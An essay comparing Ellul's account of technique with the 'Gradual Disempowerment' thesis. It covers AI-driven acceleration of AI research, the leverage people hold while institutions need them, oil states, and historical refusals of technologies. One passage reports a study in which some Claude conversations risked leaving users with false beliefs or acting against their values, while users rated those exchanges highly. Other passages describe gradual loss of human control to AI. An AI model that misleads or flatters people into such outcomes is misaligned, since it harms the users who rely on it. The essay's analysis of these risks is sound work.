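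Higher efficiency affects later research in two ways. The discoveries behind it may make the next ones easier or harder to find, and it produces more capable AI systems, which can help with the research. For each effect, Cunningham and colleagues ask by what percentage the flow of new improvements changes when efficiency rises by 1 per cent, then add the two answers. If the total is above 1, progress speeds up even without more people or chips. If it is below 1, progress slows down unless more people or chips are added.

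Steady geometric growth with fixed inputs requires a total of exactly 1. If Ellul's second law means that technique generates its own growth, it describes a borderline case that would hold only by coincidence. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, machines did little of the research, and the total was below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the total for AI using an index from Epoch AI that combines many tests of ability into one score. By their figures, 15 per cent more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 15 per cent more efficient, which adds about one point to the score. The loop therefore sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

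They then compare this with what engineers at Anthropic said about their own work. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, Claude's score rose by 16 points. At the start it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all, but by 2026 the engineers were reporting that it made them about four times as productive. That is a productivity gain of 9 per cent for each point, so one point of progress leads to only about 0.6 of a point more. That 0.6 leads to another 0.36, and so on, until the effect dies away at a total of about 2.5 points, so AI would make a large difference to progress but could not sustain it.

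The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and if the true gain was twofold, each point brought only 4.4 per cent. But they assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, while one estimate they list has it rising tenfold a year. With that estimate and nothing else changed, the threshold falls from 15 to about 7 per cent, which a fourfold gain would exceed. They also expect the gain per point to be increasing, so an average over sixteen points may understate how much the latest models contribute.

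### Faster, but with more of everything

In November 2026 METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times, and says METR thinks AI itself probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz also says that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the report released with the model about six weeks earlier, had put the speedup at 1.5 times or more.

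This is better evidence than a company's account of itself, though Anthropic chose what METR could see and removed parts of the report before publication, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check METR's conclusion that nothing it observed would stop the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to know by how much. METR also concluded that AI couldn't yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

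*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the question of whether the feedback loop sustains itself much like the spread of a disease. It uses a "reproduction number" that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, improvements build on one another from one development cycle to the next. The number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be fast while it is below 1, so a doubling of Anthropic's pace doesn't show whether the loop sustains itself.

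AI companies have also been adding chips, staff and money throughout. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's stock of AI chips grows more than threefold a year and that staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Some algorithmic improvements seem to help mainly in very large models. If so, a company that stopped adding chips would eventually gain little from better algorithms. To measure the loop by itself, a company would have to hold its chips and staff constant and see whether progress still sped up.

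Money could also become part of the loop if revenue from better models covered the cost of chips for their successors. So far, according to Cunningham and colleagues, outside investment pays for most of the leading companies' spending. The investors are betting on profits that haven't arrived, and they could change their minds. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

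An acceleration might also stay inside AI research. AI systems improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making a program run faster, and Cunningham and colleagues think progress on these tasks could speed up without the systems getting much better at work that is harder to judge. Ellul's laws are about all techniques together, so a loop within software would confirm them only if its results spread to fields such as medicine and administration.

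### Truer than in 1954?

Ellul's claim that technique augments itself is truer of AI research now than it was of any field in 1954. Technique then gave researchers problems to solve and better tools, but research grew only by training more people. Some of the additional researchers are now AI systems, and METR's study suggests that they already account for much of the recent acceleration. It is unknown whether AI research could keep growing with fixed human inputs, but the best published estimate is that it could not in mid-2026.

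Ellul might not have welcomed this support. In the first chapter of *The Technological System* (1980), he calls talk of machines that think or reproduce themselves "infantile anthropocentrism". He also says that no technology, however autonomous, can develop outside a given economic, political and intellectual context. He saw technical growth as a social process in which people did the work without directing it. AI that designed its successors would be self-augmenting in a more literal sense than he was prepared to accept.

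## Did people have control while institutions still needed them?

On page 92 of *The Technological Society*, Ellul calls the human being "always necessary" to technical progress, but adds that anyone with the right training will do. Kulveit and colleagues think that being necessary has protected people far more than Ellul's account suggests. They argue that states have remained "at least somewhat tethered to human needs and values" because people staff every ministry, court and barracks, and they say much the same of markets and culture. If Ellul is right, people lost most of their control long before AI, which threatens only the little they kept.

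The disagreement is partly about what counts as control. Ellul asks whether people decide where their society is going. Kulveit and colleagues make the more modest claim that states which needed people left them some influence, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. They concede that such states have also seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. If so, institutions' dependence on people would limit how badly they can treat them. That limit could exist even if nobody decided where society was going.

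A state can depend on people's work and still give them very little protection. The Soviet famine of 1932–33 killed more than five million people, most of them peasants whose grain the state depended on, and the state lasted until 1991.

### How being needed gives people leverage

People gain from being needed only if they can withhold what the institution needs. Before the Civil War, American cotton planters depended completely on the people they enslaved, but those people had almost no say in anything because the law let planters punish them for leaving.

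A labour shortage can give workers more freedom or less. The Black Death killed close to half of England's population in 1348–49, and the survivors got higher wages although Parliament tried to forbid it. In Prussia, Poland and Russia, lords who were also short of labour tied peasants to the land over the following centuries. The economist Evsey Domar argued in "The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom" (1970) that where land is plentiful, free workers can farm for themselves. Landowners who want cheap labour therefore have a reason to take away the freedom to leave, though whether they succeed depends on politics.

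Ellul remarks that anyone with the training will do, which points to another limit. Suppose the work of 1,000 people earns a firm £100 million a year after all costs except wages, and the firm pays them £60,000 each. If a replacement costs £20,000 to recruit and train, one employee who threatens to leave can't expect to gain much more than that. All 1,000 together could stop the firm earning anything, so they can bargain over the whole £100 million. Ellul is therefore right about the single employee, and Kulveit and colleagues about the whole staff. But if an AI system could do everyone's work for £10 million a year, the firm would have no reason to pay the staff more than £10,000 each, even if they all bargained together.

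A united staff can also lose to an employer that has no AI. In August 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and those who had stayed at work kept more than half of scheduled flights going while the government trained replacements. The strike fits Ellul's argument well because the country needed air traffic controllers as much as ever but did not need those particular people.

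### Planning, wages and spending

Ellul's third chapter is about the economy. Elwell explains in *Technique and the Economy*, a chapter of his own book, that Ellul thought Marx was wrong about the economy's place in society. Ellul held that modern production needs more capital and coordination than private owners can supply, so statisticians and planners would take over the important decisions, and the public couldn't judge their work. He doubted a plan could succeed without compulsion, since firms would ignore whatever didn't suit them. Earlier in his book, Ellul had predicted the end of capitalism (p. 82), because a system that leaves good machines unused stands in the way of technique.

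Events after 1954 went largely against these forecasts. French planners set targets and steered credit toward favoured industries but seldom compelled anyone, and the French economy grew by about 5 per cent a year until the early 1970s. The Soviet Union did use compulsion, and its economy fell behind. Capitalism survived even though firms left patents unused, and it spread to most of the countries that had abolished it.

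Ellul's prediction about planning holds up better if planning includes what large firms do. In *The New Industrial State* (1967), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that big corporations plan their products, prices and even their customers' wants years ahead. He thought committees of specialists make the real decisions and shareholders mostly approve them. French government spending also grew, from roughly a third of national output around 1960 to about 57 per cent in 2024. More of economic life came to depend on specialists, as Ellul expected, but private ownership survived.

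Kulveit and colleagues report that pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of US GDP for over a century, and that consumer spending is fairly stable at around 70 per cent. People therefore do most of the work and choose most of the products.

Labour's share has been less stable in other data. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics series for businesses outside farming, it averaged a little over 60 per cent in the second half of the twentieth century. In the third quarter of 2025 it was 53.8 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The series leaves out government, so its level isn't directly comparable with the figure in "Gradual Disempowerment", but the decline is real. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, in "The Global Decline of the Labor Share" (2014), found a worldwide fall of about five percentage points between 1975 and 2012. AI can't have caused that part of the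 decline, because it couldn't yet do much office work.

Consumer spending, by contrast, rose from about 60 per cent of US GDP in the mid-1960s to about 68 per cent in 2025, because households also spend pensions, benefits, investment income and borrowed money. This counts somewhat against the argument that people who lose wages must lose their influence over what the economy makes, at least for a decline of this size. But spending has become more concentrated, so most households have less influence over what shops stock than the total suggests. Moody's Analytics, a forecasting firm, estimated in early 2025 that the best-paid tenth of American households did about half of all consumer spending, up from about 36 per cent three decades earlier.

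Union membership is closer to what Ellul meant by control. About a third of American employees belonged to a union in the mid-1950s, and about a tenth did in 2024. Employers still needed a great deal of labour, but workers had much less power to bargain together. Some firms had moved production abroad, and laws and courts had made strikes riskier. This supports Ellul's view, because it shows that people can lose most of their leverage while institutions still need them.

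It also gives Kulveit and colleagues a reason to worry, since workers can rebuild a union only while employers need its members. Wages may give little warning of when that need will end. Their paper includes a simple model, inspired by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's simulations, in which wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks and then collapse before it can do all of them. Workers in that model would earn more than ever shortly before losing nearly all their wages. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, along with the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

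### Files on everyone

Ellul's fourth chapter is about the state. According to *Technique and the State*, another chapter by Elwell, modern governments need political techniques to coordinate the economy, so their relationship to technique is very different from that of earlier states. Ellul expected these techniques to change the state in turn. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2023), he writes that technique "causes the state to become totalitarian, to absorb the citizens' life completely". He meant that the state would come to manage nearly everything its citizens did, whether or not it adopted a totalitarian doctrine or ruled by terror. He also expected the police to keep a file on every citizen.

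The files Ellul predicted now exist in many places, but he was too sure of what they would do to the state. France has a database with the photographs and fingerprints of nearly everyone who holds a French identity card or passport, but its rules don't allow officials to search the fingerprints to identify an unknown person. In 1974, *Le Monde* revealed a plan to link the government's separate files through a single personal number. A public outcry stopped the plan, and France passed its data protection law in 1978.

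Ellul's larger forecast was mostly wrong for half a century. Portugal, Greece and Spain became democracies in the 1970s, and much of Latin America, East Asia and eastern Europe followed. The trend has since reversed. The V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems, counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies for 2024. Even so, democracies became far more common while administrative technique advanced almost everywhere, so technique alone can't make a state totalitarian in the ordinary sense.

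East Germany, which kept files on several million people, came closest to what Ellul described. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. Armed police and soldiers were waiting, but local officials let the march go ahead, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Kulveit and colleagues have this kind of restraint in mind when they write that even totalitarian states need human agents.

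Four months earlier, in Beijing, Major General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead the 38th Group Army against protesters. His superiors replaced him, a military court sent him to prison, and the army went in under other officers. Soldiers can restrain a government if enough of them refuse at once, but a single general who refuses can be replaced as easily as Ellul's technician. The outcome in Leipzig also depended heavily on the Soviet Union, which had made clear that its troops would not intervene. An automated army would make an outcome like Leipzig's impossible, which is the strongest part of the case that AI would be something new.

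### Taxes, soldiers and schools

Kulveit and colleagues take their historical account of the state partly from the sociologist Charles Tilly. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), Tilly argued that rulers who needed money and men for war had to bargain with the people who could supply them. Over time these bargains produced parliaments, courts and public services. He also described rulers, such as Russia's, who relied more on force and conceded much less. His history therefore supports the claim that people gained leverage from being needed when they held something the ruler couldn't simply take, such as merchants' capital.

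The political scientist Margaret Levi explained in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) why force is a poor substitute for willing payment. No government can afford to check every taxpayer. She argued that most people pay as long as they think the government keeps its promises and others are paying too. A government that loses their trust collects less tax and has to spend more to collect it. This gives ordinary taxpayers an influence that Ellul hardly considers, though it's strongest where income is easy to hide. Payroll deduction, which governments adopted widely during the Second World War, has reduced that influence for most employees.

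The link between military service and political rights is clearest when a government needs soldiers quickly. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting young men for Vietnam, and campaigners had long used the slogan "old enough to fight, old enough to vote". The government ended the draft two years later, but eighteen-year-olds kept the vote that the need for soldiers had helped them win. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the state still wanted their taxes and their work. That is true, and it means history contains no case of a democracy that needed nothing from most of its citizens.

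Schooling supports the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* less than the paper suggests. The paper argues that states which needed educated workers and motivated soldiers invested in public education, and it cites the political scientist Agustina Paglayan. In *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), she found that European and Latin American governments tended to expand primary schooling after civil wars. Chile's did so after its civil war of 1859, particularly in provinces that had rebelled. She concluded that frightened elites built schools to teach obedience. States did depend on their people not to revolt, but they responded by trying to change what people wanted. This is much closer to Ellul's view of education as one more technique for fitting people to society.

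Schools don't always have the effect their founders intended. Kulveit and colleagues mention South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested heavily in education and democracy followed about two generations later. But the Soviet Union also educated nearly everyone, and it remained a dictatorship for about as long. Rulers' need for educated people therefore doesn't determine what those people can demand.

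### What oil states suggest

Every state so far has needed its citizens' labour, but some have needed little of their tax money. These rentier states rely largely on income from abroad, typically from oil. Kulveit and colleagues use them as their main example of governments that can ignore their people because they don't depend on them.

The political scientist Michael Ross tested the idea in "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He compared each country's level of democracy with its reliance on oil exports five years earlier, allowing for differences in income, religion and region. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic. By his estimate, a country as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 lost about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale of democracy. Other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. This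 difference would make sense if people have more control when governments need their work, because farming usually takes many more workers to produce the same revenue.

Ross found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support. They can also spend more on police and soldiers. And an economy that grows by pumping oil may not produce the educated, specialized workforce that presses for democracy elsewhere. Low taxes and the missing workforce fit the argument about need fairly well. Spending on repression fits Ellul's argument just as well, since it gives a state more technique without changing how much it depends on its people.

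In "Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?" (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that such comparisons can't separate the effect of oil from the effects of whatever else distinguishes oil countries. A country with weak institutions may fail to develop other industries, which makes oil a larger share of its exports, and it might have been a dictatorship even without oil. They instead compared each of 168 countries with itself over time, in some cases going back to 1800. When countries came to rely more on resources, they didn't become more authoritarian, and in some tests they became more democratic.

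Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in "The Big Oil Change" (2014) that the effect of oil had changed. Until the 1970s, foreign companies owned most of the oil in poor countries and kept much of the profit. Then governments nationalized the oil. In the same historical data, Andersen and Ross found that oil wealth made transitions to democracy less likely only after nationalization. Their reply is persuasive because the rentier argument is about money that the government itself controls. But it rests on a few decades and a fairly small number of countries, so the dispute isn't settled.

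In a 2004 study of the same 113 countries, "Does Taxation Lead to Representation?", Ross found that governments became more democratic when taxes rose relative to what they spent on their citizens. Higher taxes alone did not have this effect. People seem to demand a say when they think they are getting poor value for their taxes. If so, a state that funded itself from AI profits and provided generous services might face few demands, even from citizens who still had the power to press them.

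On balance, the oil studies support Kulveit and colleagues' argument, but they mostly concern dictatorships that stayed dictatorships. Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. An AI state would also need people less than an oil state does, since even Kuwait needs people to run its ministries, but it might begin with courts, parties and newspapers that most oil states never had.

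### Work, propaganda and amusement

In his fifth chapter, Ellul gives his main reason for denying that being needed gives people control. He says technical society strains people with its speed, its crowding and work that leaves them little to decide. Because it still needs them, specialists develop techniques to keep them fit for it, including vocational guidance, propaganda and organized amusement. Ellul thus expects an institution to change the people it needs to suit itself, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect it to adapt to them.

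In 1936, Western Electric began employing counsellors at its Hawthorne factory near Chicago. They listened to workers' complaints in confidence but had no authority to act on them. The company needed its workers and paid close attention to their feelings. Some workers no doubt felt better, but the company didn't have to change the work.

The evidence for propaganda's power is weaker than Ellul would have expected. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in "The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections" (2018). Their best estimate was that visits, calls and mail from American campaigns had no effect, on average, on which candidate people voted for. Ellul could reply that he was writing about the steady influence of a whole environment, which is stronger than that of any leaflet. He could also point out that opposing parties' campaigns largely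 cancel each other out.

Amusement, which is part of that environment, had a measurable effect in Italy. "The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV" (2019), by Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei, examines Silvio Berlusconi's television channels. In the early 1980s they showed films, game shows and soap operas but no news, and they reached some towns years before others. When Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, his party won about one percentage point more of the vote in towns that had received the channels early. People who had watched them as children later did worse on reading and arithmetic tests and took less part in civic life. The early programs were not political propaganda, so the result supports Ellul's view that amusement can make people easier to lead. But the effect is small, and far from the complete integration he describes.

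If amusement exists partly to keep people fit for work, as Ellul argues, then the need for work also limits amusement, because people must still be able to do their jobs. Ellul doesn't draw this conclusion himself. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy in which virtual worlds and drugs that produce pleasant moods are cheap, even as land and energy become too expensive for people. Employers have a reason to object to such drugs, but that reason might disappear in a society without employees. So even on Ellul's view of human techniques, people could lose a real protection when institutions stop needing them.

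### Linking and mutual reinforcement

Both works explain why trouble in one area spreads to others. In Ellul's account, one technique creates a need for another, as when faster weaving required faster spinning. He applies this to government as well. A state that manages wages needs statistics on prices, then controls on trade, then some means of persuading people to accept the controls. Each step solves a problem created by the last and gives officials more to do.

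Mutual reinforcement works through influence. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of tobacco companies, which for decades used their profits to shape public policy and attitudes to smoking. The companies wanted a change in culture and could pay for it, but they didn't require it as a loom requires yarn. Kulveit and colleagues call such connections "agnostic to human values", meaning that they can carry good or bad influence.

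The later history of tobacco supports this. Medical evidence, lawsuits, taxes and changing social norms eventually worked against the companies, and the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42 per cent in 1965 to about 11 per cent in the early 2020s. Linking can't easily explain this reversal, since in Ellul's account one technique creates a need for more technique, never for less. Mutual reinforcement can explain it, but only if it doesn't guarantee which way things will go. The reversal also took several decades, in a society where smokers, jurors and legislators all had independent sources of influence.

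Ellul and Kulveit and colleagues come closest on what the latter call shifted burdens. One example is a state income that would replace lost wages but leave people dependent on the government. Another is a government that protects its citizens from harmful AI-made culture and so gains the power to decide what they may see. Ellul would see both as technical solutions that create new problems. But he would say that the welfare state had already shifted the burden while the people it served still had jobs. On this point, the postwar record favours Kulveit and colleagues. European welfare states grew enormously and remained democracies, perhaps because most of the people who received benefits had also worked and paid taxes.

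### How much people have already handed over

If people are protected because institutions need them, their influence should fall roughly as AI replaces them. Researchers can begin to check this in culture by comparing how much AI makes with how much of it people use.

The marketing firm Graphite examined 65,000 English-language articles published online between 2020 and 2025. It estimated that AI was writing about half of new articles by late 2024, and that the share then stopped rising. But its companion study found that people had written about 86 per cent of the articles in Google's search results. These figures are rough because software that detects AI writing makes mistakes and may miss AI-generated text that a person has edited.

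The gap is even wider in music. The streaming service Deezer said in November 2025 that it was receiving about 50,000 entirely AI-generated tracks a day, or 34 per cent of new uploads. Such tracks accounted for about 0.5 per cent of listening, and up to 70 per cent of that was fraudulent, with bots playing the tracks to collect royalties. The comparison exaggerates how far listeners avoid AI music, because they also choose from decades of older recordings. It also isn't clear that they avoid it on purpose, since 97 per cent of people in a survey Deezer commissioned could not tell AI-generated songs from human ones.

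So far, AI has taken over much more of producing culture than of consuming it. Human audiences still decide what succeeds, with help from recommendation software. This is roughly what Kulveit and colleagues would expect at an early stage, and it shows that cheap production alone doesn't displace human work. Bots that play songs to one another are a small preview of their more extreme scenario, in which AI systems also become the audience.

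There are fewer measures of AI use in government. American federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, over twice as many as the year before, but in that total a tool that summarizes documents counts as much as one that helps decide who gets a benefit. Individual cases are more informative. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed a law about stolen water meters, and its sponsor revealed afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. The councillors had full legal power to reject the text, but none of them noticed anything that made them want to. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to use AI to draft new laws and suggest changes to existing ones.

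Australia's Robodebt scheme, an older and much simpler system, shows what officials contribute. Before 2016, welfare staff checked suspicious cases by hand and pursued about 20,000 possible overpayments a year. The government then automated the process, estimating people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, and the number rose to about 20,000 a week. The estimates were wrong for anyone with irregular work, and the government unlawfully claimed debts from more than 400,000 people. The need for staff had kept the number of errors down, as the argument about implicit alignment predicts. But ministers and officials kept the scheme going despite warnings, and courts, journalists and the people it harmed took about four years to end it.

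The most direct evidence on individuals comes from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, the last two of whom also co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment". They used AI to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for exchanges that could leave a person with false beliefs, with value judgments that weren't really their own, or acting against their own values. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, and severe potential for acting against one's values in about one in 6,000. At a million conversations a day, the first rate would mean about 770 such conversations daily. The problems were more common in conversations about relationships and health, and they became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025.

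These findings support Ellul, perhaps more than the researchers would like. The users were still needed at work and at home, yet some asked Claude to write messages to their partners and sent them unchanged. Users also tended to give higher ratings to the conversations with the greatest potential for harm. A company that needs its customers has a reason to give them what they rate highly, so here its need for them works against their independence. Ratings fell below average where there were signs that people had acted on Claude's words or judgments against their own values, and some of these people wrote that they should have listened to their intuition. But those who had come to believe something false kept giving high ratings.

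## Can a society refuse a technique that works?

It is harder for a country to abandon a technique it regrets than for a person who regrets following Claude's advice to stop asking for it. The country has to persuade many people to stop at once, including some who profit from the technique, and it has to worry about other countries that keep using it. Ellul thought societies hardly ever manage this. Kulveit and colleagues think a society could do it with AI, but they expect firms to get round many of the limits on AI and rivals to undercut the rest.

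### A strong claim and a weak one

Ellul's strong claim, on page 99 of *The Technological Society*, is that a technique is "necessarily used as soon as it is available", whether it does good or harm. He supports it with the French politician Jacques Soustelle's remark about the atomic bomb, "Since it was possible, it was necessary." His weak claim is the first of his two laws, that the whole body of techniques never shrinks unless the civilization collapses (pp. 89–90).

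A single counterexample refutes the strong claim, and nuclear weapons provide several. Sweden had the reactors, uranium and physicists to build a nuclear weapon, but gave up its programme in the 1960s. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Both remain counterexamples even if, as Ellul might say, countries that keep a bomb use it merely by owning it, since it frightens their enemies.

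It is much harder to say what would refute the weak claim. If a technique counts as long as somebody remembers it, written records are enough to keep the law true. The law is more interesting if it concerns techniques in use, but even then it rules out very little. If a country uses 1,000 methods, gives up 50 and adopts 60 new ones, the law still holds because the total has risen, even if the 50 included all the country's weapons and means of surveillance. Hardly anyone who wants to restrain a technology wants to reduce the total number of techniques.

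Cuba came closer to a real retreat. When Soviet oil and spare parts stopped arriving in the early 1990s, the economy shrank by about a third, many farmers went back to ploughing with oxen, and people in Havana rode bicycles. Cuban society didn't collapse. But nobody had chosen the retreat, and Ellul could add that Cuba is one country within a larger civilization. By that standard, only a worldwide retreat would count against him. Modern technical civilization is about 250 years old and hasn't ended, so we have little evidence about whether such civilizations can retreat without collapsing.

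The Amish, a Christian group in North America, have refused techniques deliberately and for much longer. Each local community decides what to accept, and most Amish won't own cars or connect their houses to the public electricity supply. There are about 400,000 Amish, and their number doubles roughly every twenty years. They are growing several times as fast as the American population because they have large families and most of their children stay in the community. But they rely on outsiders who use the techniques they refuse, both to buy their furniture and to defend the country, so a group can apparently refuse for generations if other people do the competing.

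### The bomb and the reactor

Ellul uses atomic energy to argue that people can't take the good techniques and leave the bad. He says that anyone who wants atomic power has to develop the bomb first, because the bomb is simpler. He thinks industrial use raises all the bomb's problems and some others.

In fact, the reactor came before the bomb. Enrico Fermi's group started the first reactor under the stands of a Chicago sports field on 2 December 1942, more than two and a half years before the first bomb test. It was a pile of graphite blocks and natural uranium that at first produced half a watt. One of the two kinds of bomb dropped on Japan used plutonium, which the Americans made in reactors, so that kind could not have been built without a reactor first.

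Ellul's argument is stronger when it comes to money. The American government paid for Fermi's reactor because it wanted plutonium for weapons, and no reactor produced a useful amount of electricity until December 1951. Britain's Calder Hall, which opened in 1956, made plutonium for bombs as well as electricity. Without the war, governments might have waited decades to pay for any of this. But the funding depended on what governments wanted, which could have been different.

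Several countries later built power reactors but no bombs. West Germany and Japan relied on American designs and on uranium from an enrichment industry that the United States had created for its weapons, so Ellul could say that their reactors still depended on another country's bomb programme. Canada is a harder case for him because its reactors ran on natural uranium and needed no enrichment plant, although its nuclear programme had begun as part of the wartime effort to build the bomb.

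The book's date explains some of this. The New Atlantis attributes part of Ellul's gloom to the early 1950s, when the memory of world war was fresh and the arms race had begun. When he published in 1954, no country had run an atomic power station for a full year. The link he noticed is real, but it is stronger in the other direction, since a country with reactors is closer to having a bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

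### Weapons and refrigerants

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which it had been developing since the Second World War. Trials over the Pacific had suggested that the weapons would work, but they take days to make anyone ill, depend on the wind, and can infect the army that uses them. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it did not want to show poorer countries a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention extended the ban to other countries but did not provide for inspections.

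The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly enlarged its own biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme's existence in 1992. This is the kind of cheating that Kulveit and colleagues fear. But a refusal can survive a rival's cheating if the rival doesn't gain much from it. The United States did not go back to making biological weapons, even after it suspected the truth, because its defence did not depend on them.

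Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, had more advantages. Earlier refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, and a leak could poison a family. CFCs were cheap, did not burn and were harmless to breathe in ordinary amounts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, and production of the chemicals it covers has since fallen by about 99 per cent.

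The treaty reversed Ellul's dilemma about rivals by changing what each side stood to gain. Members agreed not to trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed outside, so a country that refused to join would lose customers rather than gain them. Poorer countries got later deadlines and, from 1990, money to help them switch. DuPont, the largest producer, had long resisted controls, but it could expect to sell the replacements.

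They also caught a serious breach. Emissions of one CFC, used to make insulating foam, began rising after 2012. Scientists reported the rise in 2018 and traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell again within about two years.

Ellul called one section of *The Technological System* "The Absence of Feedback". He complained that the system adds new techniques to repair the damage from an error instead of correcting the error at its source, as in his example of the river that needs oxygen. The ozone treaty did correct an error at its source. Ellul could point out that scientists and governments had to impose the correction, because the chemical industry would not have made it by itself. But if people can supply the feedback, the system's lack of it is no reason to give up.

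What happened next fits Ellul's argument better. Many of the replacement chemicals turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too. Governments could refuse a substance without anyone giving up refrigerators because chemists found others that kept food cold.

### Airliners and clones

Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, flew from London to New York in about three and a half hours, half the usual time. It burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet. Only fourteen entered airline service, and it stopped flying in 2003. The US Congress had ended funding for a rival Boeing design in 1971. Ellul could call all this automatism, since the airlines compared costs and chose the cheaper aircraft. But the British and French governments had seen similar figures, and they kept paying for Concorde for years out of national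 pride and reluctance to break their agreement.

The American ban on civil supersonic flight over land is a better example of refusal, because the country gave up speed to spare people on the ground from sonic booms. In 1964 the government tested public tolerance of the noise by flying supersonic jets over Oklahoma City, producing about eight booms a day for six months. About a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with it. The ban came into force in 1973 and lasted more than fifty years. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to repeal it. Companies were then working on aircraft that might fly without an audible boom, which would remove the reason for the ban.

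The fourth case is reproduction, where experts in Ellul's time expected very little refusal. In his last chapter, Ellul reports forecasts for the year 2000 by American and Russian scientists, published in the weekly *L'Express* in 1960. They predicted that natural reproduction would be illegal and that artificial insemination would produce children from the "highest human types". One of the scientists he cites, the geneticist Hermann Muller, inspired a Californian businessman to open a sperm bank in 1980 with high-achieving men as donors. It closed in 1999, after just over 200 children had been born through it. The technique worked, but no government imposed it and few families wanted it.

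Demand for cloning people has been even lower. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the only lamb to result from 277 attempts. In 2018 Chinese scientists reported the first monkeys cloned by the same general method. They implanted 79 embryos in 21 females and got two healthy infants. Dozens of countries forbid cloning human babies. The United States has no federal law against it, but no case has been confirmed there or anywhere else.

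This refusal has held for thirty years, and societies have given up little by it. Cloning would be dangerous for the child, and infertile couples have safer methods. An employer or an army that wanted copies of its best people would have to wait about twenty years for them to grow up. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke a closely related norm, announcing in 2018 the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. A court sent him to prison for three years, and no race to edit babies followed.

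### Whether refusal only delays

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the most confident case for inevitability, and they welcome the outcome. Their essay, *The future of AI is already written*, compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put up barriers, but the water still reaches the bottom. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate every job in the economy, and the essay ends by recruiting for the company.

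They address the obvious counterexamples. They argue that Americans could nearly stop building nuclear power stations because coal, gas and dams did the same job at a similar cost. They concede that cloning looks like a real exception, but reply that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, so one generation of restraint proves little. In their view, people can refuse a technique that has good substitutes or slow benefits, but can only delay one that brings quick and overwhelming advantages.

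This claim is better than Ellul's because it predicts which refusals will fail. It also fits the four cases fairly well. The United States had nuclear weapons when it gave up biological ones, the countries that signed the ozone treaty had replacement chemicals, travellers could take ordinary jets instead of supersonic ones, and cloning offered nobody a quick advantage.

Nuclear weapons, which Barnett and colleagues choose as the true test, fit the rule less well. In 1963 President Kennedy said he could imagine fifteen to twenty-five countries having them in the 1970s. Nine countries have them now. Germany, Japan and South Korea could have built them but rely instead on an American promise of protection. The rule still holds if that promise counts as a substitute, but politicians created it, so whether a technique has a substitute is partly a matter of policy.

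The essay's other examples are the printing press, British textile machinery and encryption software, all of which escaped official control. Besides being useful, each involved something a smuggler could carry across a border, whether a book, a drawing or a computer file. A data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is much harder to hide, although a finished AI model is also a file.

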